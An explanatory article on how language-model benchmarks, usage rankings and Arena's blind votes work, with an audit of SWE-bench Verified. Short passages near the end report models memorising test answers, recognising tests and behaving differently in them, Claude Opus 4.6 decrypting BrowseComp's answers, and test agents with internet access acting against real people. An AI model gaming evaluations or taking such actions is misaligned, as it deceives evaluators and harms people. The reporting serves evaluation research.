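# Benchmarks versus community rankings of large language models, and the idea of a TIOBE-style index

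## What a ranking of language models can measure

A ranking of large language models orders AI systems such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek by test scores, users' votes, or how much people use each model. These rankings often differ, although most people consult them for the same purpose, to decide which model to use.

### Models, tokens and the ways people reach them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, on an enormous collection of text until its predictions are good. Further training on examples and ratings of answers then teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Models are hard to rank because the same one can draft a letter, translate a contract or write software, and no single task can represent all the others.

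Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and publishes the results, estimates in its profile *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages. Developers generally charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Fable 5.2, the strongest public model from the AI company Anthropic, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

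A job can use far more tokens than appear on the screen. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that too. A model working as an agent, which carries out a long job in many steps, also rereads the conversation at each step. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about a hundred read for each one written. Developers charge much less for the repeated readings, known as cache reads. The blogger Max Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts them at 96 to 99% of the tokens used when agents write code. A ranking that counts tokens can therefore give a lot of weight to a fairly small number of long automated jobs.

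Most people use language models through a chat app such as ChatGPT, either free or for a monthly fee. Programmers tend to use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model and get text back. An aggregator such as OpenRouter gives customers access to many developers' models through one account and passes each request to the model the customer names. Customers can then switch models by changing one line of code, and Woolf thinks this has made models close to a commodity.

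The same model is often sold through several of these routes at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's own subscriptions, its own API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Usage is even more dispersed for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. The owner of those computers can use the model without anyone else knowing how much. A usage count is therefore nearly always a sample of the traffic on one route, whose users may not resemble those elsewhere.

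### One office, three right answers

Suppose a property-management office with ten staff wants a model to help with tenants' email and is choosing among three. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest test score. The staff already know OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol from ChatGPT. Muse Ember, a small model from Meta, costs a twentieth as much per token as Sol and an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2. The office gets 2,000 emails a month, and each takes about 1,000 tokens to read and 200 to answer. The office and its email are invented, but the scores and prices are real. Sol's come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Ember's from its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

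| Model | Score on the Intelligence Index | Price per million tokens, read / written | Monthly bill for the mail, before any reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $8 / $40 | $32.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $2 / $10 | $8.00 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.40 |

The Intelligence Index is a composite index, which means it combines a model's scores on several tests into one number. It currently uses nine tests, ranging from office projects and programming to physics problems.

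If the office wants to know which model can do the hardest work, the answer is Fable 5.2. This is a question about capability, meaning what a model can do when tested under stated conditions. If a tenant disputes five years of service charges and somebody has to reconcile the invoices with a stack of leases, a mistake would cost far more than any model, so Fable 5.2's extra points are probably worth the price. An average task on the index costs $26.54 with Fable 5.2 and takes it 44 minutes, while Ember's average is 14 cents. This gap of about 190 times is much wider than the gap in token prices because Fable 5.2 also uses more tokens per task. Two hundred jobs of this kind a month would cost about $5,300 with Fable 5.2 and $28 with Ember.

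For sorting the daily mail into repairs, rent and complaints, the office cares instead about practical usefulness, which is how much a model helps particular people with their own work after accounting for cost, speed and reliability. Ember could well be the best choice, but its 36 points are a poor guide to whether it is. On AutomationBench-AA, one of the nine tests, it scores 68.1%, level with Meta's much larger Muse Wonder, which costs about fifty times as much per index task. Ember is also less prone to making things up. When it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, it guesses 17.4% of the time, against 55% for Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. It achieves this largely by declining to answer 64% of the questions. That would frustrate someone looking up facts, but it may be just right for sorting mail if the model can pass the hard cases to a person.

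At this volume, however, price hardly matters. Switching from Fable 5.2 to Ember saves under $32 a month, less than the cost of a few hours of anyone's time. Price starts to determine the choice of model at the scale of AT&T, the American telecoms company, which handles about 45 billion tokens a day. AT&T already runs some 40% of its AI work on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year, according to *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 that draws on Financial Times reporting. The same article quotes the technology chief of the dating app Tinder, whose projected AI bill for the year rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July. He judges the most advanced models good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. A higher score makes little difference for such work, and Tinder has begun sending some users' requests to open-weight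 models instead.

The remaining model, Sol, is the one the staff already know and will actually be using on Monday. Its advantage is popularity, which means how much a model is chosen, used or talked about, whatever the reason. Familiarity is useful because the staff have saved instructions that work, know the model's usual faults and can ask each other for help. At $8 a month, switching to Ember would not save enough to pay for the first hour of retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also presents Sol as the model for everyday work and Astra, which is more expensive, as the model for the hardest projects, so the staff's habit may have led them to a sensible choice. They may equally have settled on Sol because ChatGPT was the first chatbot anyone in the office had heard of.

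The office wants a model that is useful to it, but it can't look up usefulness, which varies from office to office. Capability and popularity are both evidence of usefulness. A capability score leaves out price, speed and fit with the job. Popularity reflects all three, since people weigh them when they choose, but it also reflects advertising, default settings and habit, and a count alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

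The same split appears across the whole market. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model from China, was first on OpenRouter's usage leaderboard in September 2026 after its usage rose 172% in a week. A version from the following month scores 33 on the Intelligence Index, about half of Fable 5.2's score. Both rankings are correct, since they measure different things, usage and benchmark performance.

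### Who supplies the numbers

A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Researchers or a testing firm produce the data by writing or collecting the tasks, running every model on them and counting the successes. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model gets a point when its final answer exactly matches the stored one. Anyone with the tasks and access to the models can repeat the measurement.

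Preference rankings use votes from the public. On Arena, the best-known site of this kind, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the wins and losses into ratings. There is no answer key, so each voter decides what "better" means, and the method can cover requests with no single correct answer, such as a wedding speech.

It isn't obvious whether votes belong with tests or with popularity. Verbrugge and Weltevreden, in *Understanding the Landscape of AI Rankings*, separate rankings of performance from rankings of adoption, and they put Arena with performance, next to Artificial Analysis. There is a good case for that, since a voter who can't see the names is judging the answers and not the brand. Still, a vote records what somebody liked, and people can like an answer that is wrong. The two authors are much warier of sites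 where visitors simply up-vote a named product, which they regard as easy to manipulate. (They run a popularity ranking of their own, based on signals such as web traffic and reviews, so they are not neutral about which methods deserve trust.)

Usage counts come from the companies that carry the traffic. The unit may be tokens, requests, users or money spent, and the order of the models can change with the unit. An app's design can also affect the count. Mammouth, an app that offers several companies' models side by side, ranked five of them by the number of prompts its users sent to each between 6 and 30 June. Mammouth's *Introducing LLM Popularity Index* describes five buttons of equal size, one for each model, but pressing the Enter key sent the prompt to Llama, Meta's model. Some of Llama's prompts presumably came from users who found the Enter key convenient rather than from users who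 preferred Llama.

### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

Psychologists worked out the general form of this problem long before chatbots, because they too measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. AIME, an American school contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score shows that a model can solve AIME problems, but someone who reads it as "good at mathematics" may be surprised when the model makes mistakes with larger and messier numbers.

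Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles that introduced them offered evidence that the test measured what it claimed to. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader of a ranking can't tell a real lead from luck. The review stops at 2024, and some newer tests look more like real work. The Intelligence Index, for instance, now includes multi-week office projects with thousands of source files. Votes and usage counts also need evidence that they measure what they are claimed to. A company's token count measures how many tokens passed through that company, but its publisher would have to show that it also measures how good the models are.

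Even a valid measure can become unreliable once people have a reason to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Goodhart's Law*, Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a car dealer pays its staff by the number of cars they sell, they will sell more cars, some of them at a loss, and the owner will no longer be able to judge how the business is doing from the sales figures.

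Developers advertise their benchmark scores, so they have the same kind of incentive. They can train a model on questions like those in a public test, and sometimes on the questions themselves. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight in its index to test sets it keeps private, which it said was to prevent gaming. In the same update, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the best models scored so high that the test no longer separated them. This saturation can come from honest progress, but it also requires people to keep writing new tests.

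The TIOBE index ranks programming languages every month by how much material about each one search engines find on the public internet. *TIOBE Index for March 2026* (Ticong, 2026) reports Python in first place with 21.25%. People who distrust benchmarks might want a similar index for language models because it would have no test questions that a developer could train a model to answer.

Developers could still aim at a ranking by use through means other than training, such as price. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Woolf attributes the year's price cuts to competition, including from open-weight models, and there is no sign that OpenAI had a leaderboard in mind. But a cut of that size would tend to raise a model in any ranking by use without improving its answers.

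## SWE-bench Verified and the limits of static benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a static benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each based on a request to fix something in real software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and AI companies soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and advised other developers to do the same. Because the tasks are public, several groups have checked them one by one, and their findings cover most of the ways a test score can mislead someone choosing a model.

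### How the test works

Each SWE-bench task takes an issue that an open-source project has already resolved on GitHub, the website where such projects usually keep their code. An issue is a user's description of a fault in the software. To resolve it, someone writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge the fix into the code or ask for changes.

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user reported that Django's login function queried the database even when it received no username. The human fix made the function stop early if the username or password was missing. A model that attempts this task gets the text of the user's report and all of Django's code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. It doesn't see the human fix or the tests that decide its score.

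A program then applies the model's change and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and passes after the human fix. The second group passes before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the model's change broke something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and a model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 tasks, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They came from 12 Python projects, and many were unfair. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were so vague that a programmer could reasonably read them in several ways. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real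 software problems.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting it

Scores rose quickly at first. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, puts the best models of early 2025 at 40 to 52%. By August 2025, the leading models scored 70 to 75%. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

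OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the issue didn't mention. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three faults, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only the last.

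The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and a model at 81% would have only about 3 points left to gain, not 19. The benchmark had therefore come close to saturation well before any model scored 100%. Chance also matters more at this stage. With 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points either way, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better.

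The share of bad tasks is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, put it between 5% and 10%, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI's 16% could be too low, because its engineers audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and most tasks with tests that are too easy to pass would be among those they didn't audit.

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. This information apparently came from text about later versions of Django, which a programmer fixing the fault at the time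 could not have read. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Memory could account for a gain of that size, but this doesn't prove that it did, because older models may have solved some of the tasks too.

To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 rounds per task. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to an astronomy library, along with the programmer's comment above it. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the issue and the fix, down to the line numbers. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed some, so OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for leaks. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the tasks,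 but it didn't measure how much this raised each model's score.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and seemed less contaminated. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

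These faults can raise scores as well as lower them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones, so a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least 10 points from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of those tasks have such thin tests that an incomplete fix passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

Benchmarks outside programming also have bad answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic fields, and developers often report a model's result on it as a single percentage. *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that errors in other large benchmarks have changed the order of models, and that nobody had yet worked out how much this affects the exam. The usual scoring rule is a problem even when the key is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that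 most tests give no credit for "I don't know". A model can therefore only gain by guessing, although a person relying on the answer would often prefer to be told that the model doesn't know.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Even if the tests were flawless and no model had seen the tasks, a high score would not show whether a software project could use the code, a question METR has studied twice.

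METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Its fixes passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the fixes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing fixes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had gaps in their documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring a passing fix up to standard, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole job.

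This was a small study, and METR's own staff did the judging. For the second study, METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 issues, mixed with 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one.

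The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. Reviewers evidently differ, or change their minds, about code already in use. METR allowed for this by treating 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even then, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't really fix the fault.

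METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Time horizon when tests decide | Time horizon when maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
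| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 is the second-best of the five models on the tests, but level with the oldest when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are rough because the tasks don't vary much in length, and differences of a few minutes in the right-hand column may well be noise. But METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, which is consistent with the maintainers' decisions. A buyer who chose GPT-5 over Claude Opus 4 because of its test scores could easily have ended up with code that needed more cleanup.

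The gap is limited evidence of what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the style problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is also well behind today's best models. The comparison mainly shows what somebody would have got by submitting a model's first answer without reading it.

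OpenAI's audit and METR's results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different tasks. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are bound to be common. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check, and METR found a valid fix that the tests had rejected in just one of them. Tests can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and neither problem is visible in the average score.

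Psychologists would describe METR's finding as a lack of content validity, which Bean and colleagues define as how well a test's tasks represent all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified does better than most benchmarks in this respect because its tasks are real, which was rare among the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed. But the human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study. Good software also has to be readable, documented and consistent with the code around it, and SWE-bench's tests check none of this.

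### Cost, speed and models that recognise a test

A model gets the same point on SWE-bench whether it fixes the fault in two minutes for ten cents or in two hours for fifty dollars. This matters more to a business paying a monthly bill than to a laboratory that wants to know what is possible. Some testers now publish cost and time beside the score. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in June that it divides the total cost, time and output of a run by the number of tasks. The 190-fold difference in cost between Claude Fable 5.2 and Muse Ember comes from these per-task figures. They don't affect a model's place in the index, though, and they don't include the half-hour that a person may spend repairing the result.

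A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell. The researchers asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of models at work came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Given one record of each kind at random, the worst model would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model in each company's family did best, so the problem is likely to grow.

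A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. The best evidence on behaviour comes from safety tests, in which an agent meets a warning or a restriction in the middle of a long job and has to decide what to do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in such tests with the same models in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. Wrong guesses about what the examiner wanted seem to have misled the models.

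These results probably don't apply directly to programming scores, where the aim is usually obvious. A public test carries a more direct risk when the model can search the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted its answers.

### A model's ceiling and its floor

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do hard tasks, but someone who gives a model routine work needs to know whether it will do easy ones every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, tests this with 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

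The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their ceiling, which gives credit for at least one success in four tries, was 100% on the families of closely related questions. Their floor, which requires consistently correct answers over repeated tries and across the questions in a family, averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4%. The models could therefore answer all of these questions but didn't always do so.

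A small error rate adds up when a job has many parts. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The property-management office with 2,000 emails a month would have about 60 mistakes to find. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of mistake, since filing a rent query under complaints wastes a minute, while overlooking a gas leak could kill someone.

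The gap between ceiling and floor also varies widely between models. Among the 18 models, it ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent to 80.1 for the least consistent, which could solve nearly every family sometimes but fewer than a fifth of them reliably. These two models would look almost equal on a test that gave credit for one success in four attempts. Changing the scoring rule separated them without new questions, so it is an easy way to get more use out of a saturated benchmark.

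The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, which excluded the enormous number of easy questions that models always get right. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how reliable models are at easy work in general. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an office that only sorts written messages has less to worry about than one that wants a model to look at tenants' photographs of damp ceilings.

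### How a composite index is assembled

A composite index lessens the damage that any one bad test can do. The best-known example is probably the Intelligence Index, whose current version, 5.0.1, averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights:

| Category, 25% each | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
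|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks within long office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
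| | CritPt | Hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

Several of the scoring rules address the faults described above. A model scores zero on an AutomationBench task if it does something the task forbids, however much of the work it completes. FrontierCode uses quality criteria as well as tests, and one serious failure means a zero. AA-Omniscience gives two-thirds of the weight to correct answers and one-third to avoiding made-up ones, so a model gets some credit for declining to answer instead of making something up.

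Artificial Analysis must put all the test results on one scale before averaging them. Some tests already give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase gives a chess-style rating, based partly on comparing two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. GPT-5.5 on its medium setting has a rating of 1,000 by definition, so it scores 500/2,000, or 25%. Another 100 rating points would add 5 percentage points on this test and 0.75 points to the whole index.

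The rest is an ordinary average. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, a French model, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The average of the four is 26.05, and its published total is 26.0. Somebody who saw only the total would not know that the model did about three times as well on office work as on science. (Part of the difference may be that the science tests are harder.)

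The weights are a judgement about which work matters, and they can decide the order of two models. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 60 | 45 |
| Coding | 40 | 60 |
| Science | 40 | 55 |
| General | 60 | 44 |
| Total with 25% for each category | 50 | 51 |
| Total with 30% for knowledge work and 20% for coding | 51 | 50.25 |

Model B leads when every category counts equally. Moving five percentage points of weight from coding to knowledge work puts Model A ahead. The property-management office writes no software and does no science. If it gave those categories no weight, Model A would win 60 to 44.5.

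Averaging also assumes that the tests have something in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions for testing this assumption. Scores on tests of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, should rise and fall together from model to model, and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities. A combined score is good evidence of a general ability if both conditions hold, but otherwise it is closer to a sum of unrelated scores.

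Artificial Analysis revises the index often. On August 6, 2026, it replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, which raised scores slightly and left the order much the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The September update changed the mix of tests by removing GPQA Diamond and favouring private test sets. The current version of AA-Briefcase uses a new rating formula that accounts for how good each judge is. These changes keep the index useful, but a model's score can move without any change in the model. Claude Opus 5's leading score of 63 in August therefore shouldn't be compared with Fable 5.2's current 65.

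The judges for AA-Briefcase are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies whose products usually lead the index. Artificial Analysis uses all three to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own company. This should help, though perhaps not with biases that all three judges share, such as scoring polished presentation too highly.

### Why benchmarks remain useful, and how to repair them

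METR still considers benchmarks a reasonable way to compare models, as long as readers treat them as one piece of evidence. In its study, the automatic tests passed every human fix on every run, while experienced maintainers rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had already accepted. Human judgement is closer to what users care about, but it is slower, more expensive and harder to repeat.

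A benchmark also tests a defined skill, using tasks that others can check. OpenAI's engineers could open the pylint task, read the tests and show why a correct fix would fail. It's hard to imagine a similar audit of a ranking based on usage, because a token count doesn't record whether the answer was good.

Testers can also run a benchmark before release, when there is no usage to count. OpenAI uses test results to help decide whether a model is safe to deploy, a decision it makes long before a popularity ranking would have any data. The need for early testing is clearest with dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because a government can't wait for usage data to find out whether a model has them. These tests also carry risks. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused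 its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents with internet access acted against real people. The institute tightened its controls before resuming most of its testing in the autumn.

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis runs a private set of 657 AutomationBench tasks, and the Google team published only about a fifth of Humanity's First Exam. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, but uses it to detect contamination, since a model that does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones has probably seen the public ones. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for faults like those that OpenAI found, and readers have to trust the tester. About 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken even though anyone could inspect its public tasks, so it would be optimistic to assume that private sets are cleaner.

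Testers can also replace the questions regularly, which deals with saturation but means new scores can't be compared with older ones. OpenAI would now like experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing. It also favours having trained reviewers grade the work, as in GDPval, its test of professional tasks, where the specialists who write the tasks keep them private. Human grading would address much of what METR found, but it costs far more than running a program, so benchmarks that depend on it will probably be smaller or less frequent. Developers will still target them, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

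A business can avoid several of these problems by writing its own test. The property-management office could take 100 old emails that its staff have already sorted into repairs, rent and complaints, remove the tenants' names, and run the emails through each model. At the prices given earlier, this would cost about $1.60 with Fable 5.2, 40 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol and two cents with Muse Ember, not counting any reasoning tokens. The emails have never been on the public web, and sorting them is exactly the work the office wants done. Staff can also time the answers and count the corrections.

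The main weakness of such a test is its small size. If Ember sorts 90 of the 100 emails correctly, its true rate could easily be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, so a score of 93 for Sol would not show that Sol is better. The office would learn more by reading the emails where the two models disagree. If Ember only misfiled rent queries, the cheap model will do, but if it misfiled a report of a gas leak, the office should add more emergencies to the test before deciding.

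## Arena: turning blind votes into a ranking

On Arena, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research group from UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Its founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, wrote in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they wanted to avoid the contamination of static benchmarks and to cover open-ended requests, so they let visitors supply the questions and judge the answers.

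The project later moved to its own website under the name LMArena. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and has since shortened its name to Arena.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose someone from the property-management office visits the site and types "Write a short, polite reply to a tenant whose boiler has broken down". Arena chooses two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can send follow-up messages to both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons the visitor can then choose from: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

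A model could still reveal its identity before the vote by mentioning its name or developer, so the founders used a keyword filter to remove such conversations from the data.

Visitors can't choose which models they get. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, give every public model roughly the same chance of selection, with extra appearances for new and leading models. Arena then reweights the votes so that frequent appearances don't raise or lower a rating. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the ranking.

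### From votes to ratings

The simplest way to rank the models would be by the percentage of votes each one wins, but a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns the results of paired comparisons into one strength rating per competitor. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models, the probability that a voter prefers A is:

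P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Elo ratings in chess use this scale. If A has 1,515 points and B has 1,500, the exponent is −15/400, or −0.0375. Ten to that power is about 0.917, so A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.917), or 52%. With a lead of 100 points, A wins 64% of the time, and with a lead of 400 points, 91%.

A 15-point lead can separate first place from fifth, yet 48 out of 100 voters would prefer the lower-ranked model's answer. With a 100-point lead, more than a third of voters would still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer.

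The ratings are the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Since every model is on the same scale, the ratings also give predictions for pairs of models that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings could represent their preferences.

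Arena ratings are meaningful only relative to one another. Arena fixed an older open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and placed the others relative to it (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). A rating of 1,500 therefore doesn't show that a model's answers are good. The formula uses only wins, losses and ties, so it can't record that a voter thought both answers were bad.

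### Margins of error and shared ranks

Ratings depend partly on which visitors happen to vote. Arena therefore calculates a confidence interval for each rating, a range of values reasonably consistent with the votes.

The intervals can be wide. If two equally good models faced each other 1,000 times, the winning percentage would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is equivalent to about 22 rating points. A 15-point lead would be well within that margin, and it would take about 2,100 direct votes to distinguish such a lead from a tie. (In practice, a model's votes come from comparisons with many opponents, so the calculation is more complicated.)

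Chiang and colleagues' ranking method allows for this uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that the bottom of their interval is above the top of its own. Here is an example with invented ratings:

| Model | Rating | Confidence interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 1,494 to 1,506 | 1 |
| Q | 1,490 | 1,478 to 1,502 | 1 |
| R | 1,485 | 1,480 to 1,490 | 2 |

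P and Q share first place because their intervals overlap. R is second because P is clearly better, even though R's interval also overlaps with Q's. Q benefits from its wide interval, which usually means fewer votes. With more votes and the same rating, it might drop to second. Chiang and colleagues designed the method so that it would rarely rank a model too low, and they note that the opposite guarantee is also possible. A new model's shared first place may therefore mean only that Arena doesn't yet have enough votes to show that another model is better.

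### One rating for many kinds of request

A model's overall rating also depends on what visitors ask. In the founders' data, the requests fell into 600 topics, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions. The largest topic made up only about 1% of requests.

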